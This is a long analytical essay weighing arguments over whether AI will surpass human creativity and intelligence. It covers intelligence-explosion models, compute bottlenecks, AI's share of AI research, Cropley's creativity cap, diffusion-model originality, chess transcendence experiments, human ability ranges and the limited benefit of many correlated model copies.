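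His other main argument is about science, which he considers the closest thing we have to a system that improves itself. Better tools help scientists make better tools, yet he says progress has been linear. Physics advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and mathematics was moving no faster in 2017 than in 1920. Science takes more and more effort to maintain this steady output, with scientists training longer and working in ever narrower fields.

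MIRI broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames the way people organise science. It argues that no human brain can hold all that is known and every newborn starts from nothing, whereas people can copy what a machine has learned. MIRI also objects that the world economy, another system that builds on its own output, has grown exponentially. Neither side has a good unit for scientific progress, so calling it linear is mostly a judgement about how important various discoveries were.

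If Chollet is right that progress is linear, it has no ceiling and will eventually pass any fixed level. Chollet allows that civilisation may eventually produce "artificial brains with greater intelligence than that of a single human". He denies only that such brains would then advance rapidly on their own.

### Gains that shrink at every step

The intelligence explosion depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, under which a system 10% more intelligent than its maker can make a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

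Gains of 10% per step compound quickly. After two steps the total is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the starting level. After 48 steps it is about 97 times, and after 49 it is more than 100 times.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a 10% gain leads to one of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time:

| Step | Gain | Total, compared with the start |
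|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.100 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.155 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.184 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.199 |
| 5 | 0.625% | 1.206 |
| No end | Halving each time | Never above about 1.214 |

Each system in this series improves on the one before, without end, but none is ever more than about 21% above the first. The series therefore has a ceiling even though there is no physical barrier.

Shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If successive gains were 10%, then a half of 10%, a third, a quarter and so on, the total would grow without limit, but it would take about 620 steps to double and more than ten billion billion to grow a hundredfold. Diminishing returns can therefore mean a ceiling, growth too slow to distinguish from one, or only a modest delay, depending on how fast the returns diminish.

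Chalmers's series begins above the human level, so even the version that stops at 21% leaves machines ahead. But a series that began at an average person's ability might stop short of the best people's.

Chalmers thinks returns may well not diminish, because a 10% gain could lead to all sorts of breakthroughs and then a bigger gain next time. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when there was plenty of easy progress to make, so it doesn't show that returns stay high over many generations of machines. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, and notes that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse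 at designing machines.

Thorstad's objection succeeds against the example, because nobody can infer the shape of a long curve from one point on it. But Chalmers also argues that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

### A model of the loop

Economists replace "intelligence" in this argument with something easier to measure. Let S stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed set of computers can do with it, and let R stand for research effort. A common model is:

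growth rate of S ∝ R^λ × S^(−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually 1 or a little less, because researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software is four times as good, the same effort produces half the percentage growth.

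While people do the research, R depends on how many of them there are. If AI does all of it, R depends on S. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the ratio λ/β is above 1. It slows down if the ratio is below 1. For illustration, suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software quality takes a year:

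| Ratio λ/β | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 57.1 | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even in the slow case this happens within 25 years, because a ratio below 1 slows growth without stopping it. In the fast case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after less than eight years. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, because a fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, one of which must be the best. The ratio therefore has to fall as software gets close to that limit.

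The model also implies that harder ideas need not bring growth to a halt. A commenter on *Summary* points out that progress can accelerate even if each doubling is harder than the last, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. In Thorstad's own chip figures, capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21.5 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. For growth to have stayed steady, the ratio λ/β must have been about 21.5 divided by 4.2, or roughly 5. That is far above the threshold of 1, even though chip research became much less productive.

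That doesn't mean chips could have caused an explosion, because chips did not do the research on chips. But the figures count against Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence*, which assumes that capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. In the terms used here, Bostrom took β to be zero, so that improvements never get harder. Thorstad cites the eighteen-fold rise in effort as proof that improvements do get harder.

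Researchers have estimated the ratio for AI software from past data. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below 1, so the estimates don't show whether growth would speed up or slow down. The essay also says that the underlying data measure both research effort and its results very imperfectly, and it favours experiments as the remedy.

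### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

AI researchers test most ideas by training a model and seeing how well it does, so they need computers as well as ideas. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra computers, most of them might have to wait for computer time. But MIRI guessed in 2017 that faster thinking would help more than faster computers: researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast would make progress perhaps 50 times as fast, while computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

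Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra thinking can largely replace extra computing power, for instance through better-designed or smaller experiments, and an explosion requires only that λ/β be above 1. If it is below 1, the supply of computers caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, partly because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

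One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the firms responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest computing power can replace researchers. An elasticity of substitution above 1 indicates that it can, and on this test the elasticity was 2.58.

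Whitfill and Wu then replaced a firm's raw computing power with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the latest model. Such experiments need far more computing power than they used to, because leading models have become much bigger. With this one change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

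The same history therefore gives opposite answers, and both rest on only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power went to research, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every firm in every year. Using a fixed fraction is a particular problem for the estimate near zero, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The higher estimate treats raw computing power as the right thing to count. If it were, allowing for the size of the latest models should not have changed the result, but it changed it a great deal.

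Even a strict limit on computing power would apply only to growth from software alone. Whitfill and Wu held the supply of computers fixed to study what could happen in a short time, but companies keep buying more. The computation behind leading models is growing fivefold a year, according to Suleyman's figures. A shortage would slow AI progress to the pace at which people can build chips and power stations, but it would not impose a ceiling.

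### How much AI research AI now does

The model assumes that AI does all the research, which was not yet true in 2026, though AI had begun to contribute. Whitfill and Wu mention a small example of the loop, in which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, found improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%.

Anthropic has since published much larger figures for its own model, Claude. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work. The exact number should be treated with some caution because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and the company benefits from appearing to be ahead. But small errors in the ratings could not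 explain such a large rise in six months.

When AI leads a quarter of the work, the whole doesn't go much faster. If the tasks Claude led had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, the other 74% would take as long as before, and the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the tasks that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

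By the same arithmetic, most of the speedup would come late. If AI could do 90% of the work in no time, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times as fast. A modest effect now is therefore weak evidence that the effect will stay modest. Whether it grows depends on whether AI can take over the last and probably hardest parts, such as deciding what to try next. Anthropic has tested this by comparing Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

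## The case that generative models cannot be highly original

Thorstad and Chollet object to forecasts of very fast progress, and most of their arguments would apply to any kind of AI. Other critics think generative models in particular have a limit. They argue that a system that learns to produce likely continuations of human work can't make anything both very good and very new, however much data and computing power it gets.

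### Cropley's formula

The most exact version of this argument is the mathematical cap on generative AI's creativity that David Cropley published in November 2025 in *"The Cat Sat on the …?" Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity*. Dolan (2025) describes how the cap works in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is very likely. It fits, so it is effective, but everyone expects it, so it isn't novel. "Red wrench" would be novel but makes little sense. Cropley concluded that in a language model novelty falls as effectiveness rises. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, his argument comes down to two equations:

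creativity = effectiveness × novelty

novelty = 1 − effectiveness

Putting the second into the first gives effectiveness × (1 − effectiveness), which is largest when effectiveness is one half:

| Effectiveness | Novelty | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

No word choice can score above 0.25. Cropley compared this figure with data on human performance and placed it at the border between the everyday (little-c) and professional (Pro-C) levels of the Four C model. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), where he works, he said that a skilled writer or artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but "An LLM [large language model] never will." He added that about 60% of people are below average in creativity, so many of them will be impressed by what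 a model produces.

The first equation fairly expresses the standard definition, since a work with no effectiveness or no novelty scores zero. The cap comes entirely from the second equation. If effectiveness and novelty could vary separately, a work could score 0.9 on both and 0.81 overall.

The second equation uses a word's probability to measure how well the word works, but a word can be both unexpected and exactly right. Few people reading Macbeth's line about sleep for the first time would predict the word "sleeve", and the line is admired partly for that reason. The key step in a difficult proof is also hard to predict, and is admired partly because of it.

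The equation also applies to human writing. Anyone could score Shakespeare's words by how predictable they are in context, and none would score above 0.25. Cropley's argument allows people to combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, so it judges their work by its quality and a model's work by its probability. His comparison with human performance works only if the two scales measure the same thing.

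The figure of 0.25 also depends on the choice of scale. Dolan notes that the straight-line relation between novelty and effectiveness simplifies ideas from information theory, which measures the surprise of a word with probability p as log₂(1/p). If that replaces 1 − p as the measure of novelty, the maximum score is about 0.53, at p ≈ 0.37. The score still has a maximum because effectiveness is still equal to probability, but nobody has worked out where professional work would fall on the new scale.

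The argument is weaker for whole works than for single words. If a model writes 1,000 words, each chosen with a probability of 90%, each word scores only 0.09 on Cropley's formula. But the probability of the whole text is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. The model would almost certainly never write that text again, even if it produced a billion texts every second for the age of the universe. Very predictable words can therefore form a text that has never existed before. If the second equation applied to whole texts, it would give this one a novelty of almost 1 and an effectiveness of almost 0, even if the text were a perfectly clear letter.

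The calculation shows that Cropley's formula doesn't establish a ceiling, but not that models have important new ideas. New wording is easy to produce, and even a dull story about a cat may be the first to use exactly those words.

Dolan notes that the analysis assumes a model either always takes the most likely word or samples in a simple way, with no special prompting and no human editing. Cropley says expert-level creativity would require a new architecture whose ideas are "not tied to past statistical patterns". Training by reward already loosens that tie in existing architectures, because it can raise the probability of choices that people rarely make. His claim that current designs can never reach professional standards is also hard to reconcile with the proofs of long-open mathematical problems that AI systems produced in 2026.

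Cropley may still be right that models usually write formulaic prose. He cites studies in which AI-generated stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. But those studies tested particular models, and later models could do better.

### How an image generator makes something new

Critics also say that a model can only rearrange what people put into it. Researchers have studied this most closely in diffusion models, the main kind of image generator. Developers add random noise to pictures in small steps until only static is left, then train a network to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the software starts with fresh static and removes noise a little at a time.

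Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle: a perfectly trained diffusion model would not create anything. At each step, it would work out how likely it is that the noisy picture began as each of the training images, and would move the picture towards them in proportion. Leaving out some scaling factors, the rule is:

change in picture ∝ sum over all training images of (probability that this image is the source) × (this image − current picture)

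As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image becomes a more probable source and influences the picture more, while the other images influence it less. The process ends with an exact copy. The network can therefore produce a new picture only by doing imperfectly what its developers trained it to do.

Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. One is locality: the network decides how to change each pixel by looking only at a small patch around it. The other is equivariance, which here means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so it doesn't take account of where in the picture a patch is. They worked out the best that a network could do under each restriction:

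| Restriction on the network | What it can produce |
|---|---|
| None | Exact copies of training images |
| Equivariance only | Training images shifted to a new position |
| Locality only | Patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Patches from any training image in any position |

The simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. A network that processes three-by-three blocks of pixels can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the block around it. This permits a black stripe two pixels wide on a white background, because the block around each black pixel has six black pixels and three white ones, but it rules out a stripe one pixel wide. The number of permitted patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture, and nearly all of them look like neither training image.

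Small patches make this possible because there are far fewer of them to learn. There are 2⁶⁴ possible black-and-white pictures of eight by eight pixels, about 18 billion billion, but only 512 possible three-by-three patches. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) uses the same kind of count to extend the explanation to models that work with a fixed set of symbols instead of continuous shades.

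According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers had long regarded locality and equivariance as technical limitations and had not connected them with creativity. Kamb and Ganguli tested the connection by giving their equations and real trained networks the same starting static. After they set the patch size to match each network, the equations predicted individual pictures with a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network on each of four image collections, accounting for about 95% of the variation in the pixels. The equations also predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages of making a picture, the network uses only patches less than about five pixels wide, so it can start forming a leg in one part of the picture without any information about how many legs are already there.

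These small, simple models produced tiny pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They had no attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another. When Kamb and Ganguli tried the theory on a network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still much better than the 0.48 they got by assuming that the network copies training images. Attention often seemed to turn the patchwork into a recognisable object, but they had no theory of how. Commercial image generators use attention and are far larger, so nobody knows how much of their output the patchwork explains.

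Even for small models, locality is only part of the explanation. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a standard network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The usual version produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version that shrank the image one more time inside the network, so that each pixel depended on a larger area, mostly reproduced the training photographs. A version that shrank it one time fewer produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the network's capacity in a different way made the pictures blurry, even though each pixel still depended on an area of the same size. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the network's built-in tendencies suit the kind of picture it is meant to produce.

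So originality in these models depends partly on good engineering. The limitation that lets a network make a new face can also make it produce a distorted one, and a network that fits its examples too well reverts to copying them. Training a model harder on the same pictures would therefore not make it more original.

### Between the examples or beyond them

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, studies a different imperfection. Neural networks tend to learn a smoothed version of the function that guides the removal of noise. In the simplest case, the training data are two numbers, −1 and 1. A perfect model would send every starting point to one of them. Smoothing creates a middle zone where the pull towards the examples is weaker, and points that start there end up spread between −1 and 1. If the zone runs from −0.5 to 0.5, a point that starts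 at 0.25 finishes at 0.5. A point that starts at 0.8 is outside the zone and finishes at 1.

Chen calls this filling-in perhaps the simplest form of meaningful creativity. He proves most of his results for data along a single line, and his experiments extend them to some simple curves. The model fills the gaps between its examples, but in the two-number case it never produces anything below −1 or above 1.

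If every generative model worked this way, critics would be right that models only mix what they have seen, but mixing can produce important new ideas, such as Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. Changing the rules of a style, which Boden calls transformation, is harder to explain as filling in gaps. Neither Chen nor Kamb and Ganguli show a model changing a style's rules, although their experiments were not designed to test for it.

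Another version of the rearrangement argument is that each generated picture is made from particular people's pictures. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how Zheng Dai and David Gifford tested this. They built image generators out of many small networks, each trained on a different part of a collection of images. They then switched off the networks trained on a certain picture to find out what the generator would have produced without it. The collections ranged from 256 to more than 160,000 images. The larger the collection, the less any one image affected the output, and with enough data they could often remove every picture by a given artist without changing the result.

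Gifford takes this as evidence that the models are creative and don't simply copy. It is good evidence against the idea that each output is a collage of a few identifiable works. But an output can be independent of each artist and still depend heavily on all of them together. If a thousand artists paint in similar ways, removing any one of them will make little difference, but removing them all could make a large one. Dai and Gifford did not test language models, and whether the same thing happens in them is still an open question.

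### Outplaying the people it learned from

A related argument is that a model trained to imitate people can at best equal them. Live Science reports that many experts expect AI's output never to be better than its input.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They trained language models on games from the online chess site Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The models read each game as a string of text and learned to predict what came next, without seeing a board or being told the rules or which players were better. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and models trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500.

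The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely option. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts people would. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a model can't outscore the best player it learned from, because its score is the average of those players' scores. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely move, which works like a majority vote among the players.

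Suppose that each player finds the best move 40% of the time, and that the other 60% of choices are spread over many different mistakes. A model that imitates the players faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time, while a model that always picks their most common move finds it every time. But if most players make the same mistake, the second model will always make it too.

In the real games, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves matching the first choice of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, from about 23% to about 30%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, probably those where weaker players tend to blunder. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because stronger players' moves vary less, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out. That model's training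 games did vary less, at least in positions common enough to compare.

The experiment also counts against Cropley's formula. A model that always picks the most likely move makes the least novel choice available, yet it plays better than the people it learned from. It also does this in new situations, since most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data.

Zhang and a different group of colleagues later looked for other ways in which a model can surpass its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three:

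- Denoising is the majority vote, where different people's errors cancel out.
- Selection relies on people writing more about what they know well. If lawyers write most of the text about law, a model can learn law mainly from lawyers and medicine mainly from doctors, and so cover more than any of them.
- Generalisation joins facts that no single person has put together. If one expert knows who wrote a song and another knows where that person was born, a model may be able to say where the songwriter was born.

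Abreu and colleagues tested these with invented facts about fictional people and places, so the model could not have encountered them before. To test denoising, they simulated 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes. A small language model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. But they acknowledge that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, which voting doesn't remove.

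These experiments refute the general claim that an imitator can't be better than those it imitates, but they provide much less evidence about originality. Zhang and colleagues state that their chess result is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. A rating of 1500 is also far below a chess master's.

Majority voting may even work against originality. It removes one person's blunder, but also the brilliant idea that only one person in a hundred would have. A vote among doctors in Semmelweis's time would have rejected handwashing. A chess position usually has a best move that votes can converge on, but a novel has no single best next sentence, and the one most writers would choose is likely to be ordinary. Generalisation is more promising, because connecting facts from separate fields is one way people make discoveries. However, the connections in these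 tests were very simple.

### Bodies, stakes and intentions

Some philosophers think the limit has nothing to do with probabilities or training data. Zappulli's *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* bases its argument on the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text. In one of its stories, Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than a hundred pounds. People normally made gourds into water containers and ladles, so he tries both. The container is too heavy to lift and the ladle is too big to scoop anything, so he destroys the gourd. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a boat and float on the rivers and lakes.

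In Zappulli's reading, Huizi fails because he considers only the ways of thinking about gourds that his culture has taught him, while Zhuangzi sees the same object differently. On this view, the world has a structure of its own but, like an inkblot, can be seen in many ways, and creativity is the ability to find a new one. Zappulli argues that this takes a living body that interacts with the world and tries out different ways of grasping it. He contrasts this with Boden's theory, in which creativity works on ideas a person already has. He says language models do something similar when they arrange the tokens (words and parts of words) already in their vocabulary.

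The contrast about tokens is weaker than it looks, because novelists also arrange words they already know, and the novelty is in what the arrangement means. Zappulli's stronger point is that people can discover things by handling them. Someone who has watched a gourd bob on a river has a direct reason to think of a boat, while a model trained only on text depends on someone having written about things that float.

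De Jaegher (2025), in *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity*, puts more weight on having something at stake. She argues that true creativity comes from things mattering, and that nothing matters to an AI system because it isn't alive, has no needs and doesn't have to keep itself going.

Whether these arguments set a limit on AI depends on what "creativity" means. The word can refer to a process, such as struggling with a problem one cares about, or to a product that is new and valuable. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* similarly distinguishes a functionalist view, based on what a system observably produces, from an ontological one, based on what the system is. If creativity is by definition something only living beings do, then no machine will ever be creative, even one that writes better novels than any person and solves every open problem in physics.

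The claim that AI will exceed all human creative ability is mainly about products. People who hope or fear that machines will overtake artists and scientists want to know what the machines will make. The standard definition of creativity does not mention bodies or feelings, and Cropley also limited his analysis to products.

Embodiment and stakes could still matter to the quality of a product if systems without them reliably made worse ones. Zappulli's argument can then be read as a testable prediction that AI will do badly on problems that call for a new way of seeing something. The evidence so far suggests that some kinds of new and valuable results require neither a body nor stakes. AlphaGo Zero had neither and still surpassed human players. Evolution, which has no intentions, produced wings and eyes. The case for a body is stronger where people have to learn by touching and trying, and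 the case for stakes is stronger where someone has to decide which problems are worth working on. At present, a model's users usually make that decision.

Readers value some works partly for who made them and how. A memoir of grief is valuable partly because the writer lived through the loss, and a letter from a friend partly because the friend wrote it. A machine could produce the same words, but readers who knew where they came from would not value them in the same way. AI therefore can't surpass people at making works like these, however good its writing becomes.

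## Whether matching one person leads to matching everyone

Even if generative models can be original, the everyday argument needs a further step, from a system that equals one artist or scientist to a system that equals them all. "All" can mean three different things here:

- Any given person: choose one individual, and the system can do what that individual can do.
- The best person in each field: the system plays chess like Magnus Carlsen, proves theorems like the best living mathematician and writes like the best living novelist.
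- Humanity working together: the system matches what billions of people produce when they specialise, correct one another and build on earlier work.

AI Impacts points out that no single brain can do every task as well as the brain that does it best, so the existence of brains doesn't prove that one machine could do so at a similar cost. If each brain had room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that knew enough for every career would have to store much more than a brain does, and might cost much more. The whole population of brains does prove that such a range of ability is physically possible, because it includes the best performer at every human task.

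The idea that matching one person leads to matching everyone is easiest to believe if intelligence forms a single scale. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, some forecasts of an intelligence explosion also rely on this assumption.

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people and AI models on one scale using their scores on the same tests. When it included all 38 tests, average people ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for AI for a long time, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. The researchers got a sensible order only after they removed 8 of the tests.

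### How wide the human range is

Suppose that ability at some task follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its unit of spread is the standard deviation, and about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average. Rarer levels of ability lie further out:

| Level that one person reaches in every | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 |
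| 1 million | 4.8 |
| 8 billion | 6.3 |

The best person alive would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average. A system as good as the best person in a town of a thousand would be only half that far above it.

The Policy Lab's scale shows a similar pattern when limited to technical and scientific tests. Average people are at 0.55, experts in the subject at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53, so top performers are as far above experts as experts are above average people. The lab estimated that leading models passed average people in late 2022 and experts in 2025, and projected that they would reach top performers in October 2027. Most of its human groups had only two to four scores each, and the strongest model in its data was GPT-5, which newer models have surpassed.

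People also differ greatly in direct measures of output. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. The researchers and students had already chosen their fields, so the gaps between them probably understate those in the whole population.

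Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the human range is narrow. On his scale of possible minds, the "village idiot" and Einstein are close together, far above a mouse. His argument is about how hard minds are to build. Because all human brains have nearly the same design, a developer who can build a mind like the village idiot's might need little more effort to build one like Einstein's. AI Impacts replies that similar designs don't guarantee similar performance, because the slowest runners have nearly the same bodies as the fastest. But neither a wide human range nor the existence of geniuses shows that intelligence is easy to improve. Standard deviations measure how rare a level of ability is among people, so they don't settle how much work a machine needs to reach it.

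### How long machines took to cross it

Past cases give a more direct answer. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program, in 1957, played at a rating of around 800, the level of a human beginner. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 did not show that it was the stronger player overall, because one match can't establish that. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, which is higher than any person's has ever been. AI Impacts has compiled similar histories for other tasks:

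| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | 20 or 21 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

In every row, machines that could match a beginner went on to match, or nearly match, the top human level. This took between three years and almost half a century, partly because the human ranges differed in width. For photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its beginner level from five staff and friends, whose median score was 81%. Its top human level was the 94.9% scored by one annotator who had practised. Nobody spends a lifetime training to label photographs, so the best score a person could reach is unknown. Go has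 professionals who have trained since childhood, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) measured machines against the world's top-ranked player.

How quickly programs move through the range of human ability also depends on when they start. Chess programs started on the computers of the 1950s and improved partly because computers did. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the progress in computer chess to faster hardware and the rest to better algorithms. Programs for labelling photographs reached beginner level in 2012 with AlexNet, just as large neural networks were becoming practical, and the same approach took them through the rest of the human range.

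The answer can also depend on what is counted. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that how DeepMind's program AlphaStar compares with human players depends on whether it may give commands faster than a person can. In Go, Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) counts twenty years from programs that lost to children with a large head start to one that beat the champion Lee Sedol, but only six months from the first win against any professional. Slow progress can therefore look sudden when only the top of the human range is measured.

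AI can also take a long time to close a small gap in ability. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the human level. On AI Impacts' figures, they gained about 43 rating points a year between beginner level and the program Rybka, and about 47 a year over the next fourteen years, reaching a best rating of 3558. The figure for 1957 is poorly sourced, so the two rates are best read as roughly equal. Draughts did have a ceiling, a little above the human level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) treats 2007 as the end of progress, because in that year researchers proved that perfect play by both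 sides leads to a draw and worked out how to play that way.

All five tasks in the table have a clear score, and AI Impacts could date the crossings only after they happened. No comparable record exists for novels or scientific theories, where people disagree about who the champion is.

### What a million copies would add

Once a system matches one able person, people could run a million copies of it. For work that divides into separate pieces, such as translating a million letters, the copies would be equivalent to a million able people, so matching humanity working together would need no further progress in ability. Copying would help less with discovery, which depends more on the best idea anyone has than on the number of ideas, because copies of one system tend to have the same ideas and the same blind spots.

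A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the quality of each attempt at a problem follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average attempt. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between attempts, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they are all equally good or bad together. Each attempt then has two parts, in a standard decomposition that *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) also uses:

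quality = √ρ × shared part + √(1−ρ) × own part

The shared part is the same for every copy. It might be a habit of approaching problems in a certain way, which helps on some problems and hurts on others, and over many problems it averages zero. Only the own parts differ, so only they give any benefit from choosing the best attempt:

expected best of n attempts = √(1−ρ) × expected best of n independent attempts

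The best of 1,000 independent attempts is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the attempts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, that figure is multiplied by √0.1, or about 0.316. The result is 1.02, about the same as for the best of four independent attempts.

| Correlation | Best of 1,000 attempts | Best of 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 3.44 |
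| 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

If the quality of the ideas from different copies of an AI has a correlation of 0.9, the best idea from a million copies is no better than the best from ten independent thinkers of the same average ability. Going from a thousand copies to a million improves the best idea by only about half a standard deviation.

A higher average helps much more. A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.9 fall 2.2 standard deviations short of a thousand independent people, but they would catch up if the system's typical attempt were 2.2 standard deviations better than a typical person's. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out AI matching humanity, but most of the gain has to come from a better system or more varied attempts rather than from copying a system of ordinary ability.

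People who went to similar schools and read the same journals also share blind spots, as the doctors who rejected handwashing did. The comparison depends on whether copies of an AI are more alike than people are, and by how much.

### How alike the answers are

Researchers have mostly measured how close models' answers are in meaning, which is related to ρ but not the same. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two answers get a similarity score of 1 if their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0.

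Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave a range of models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

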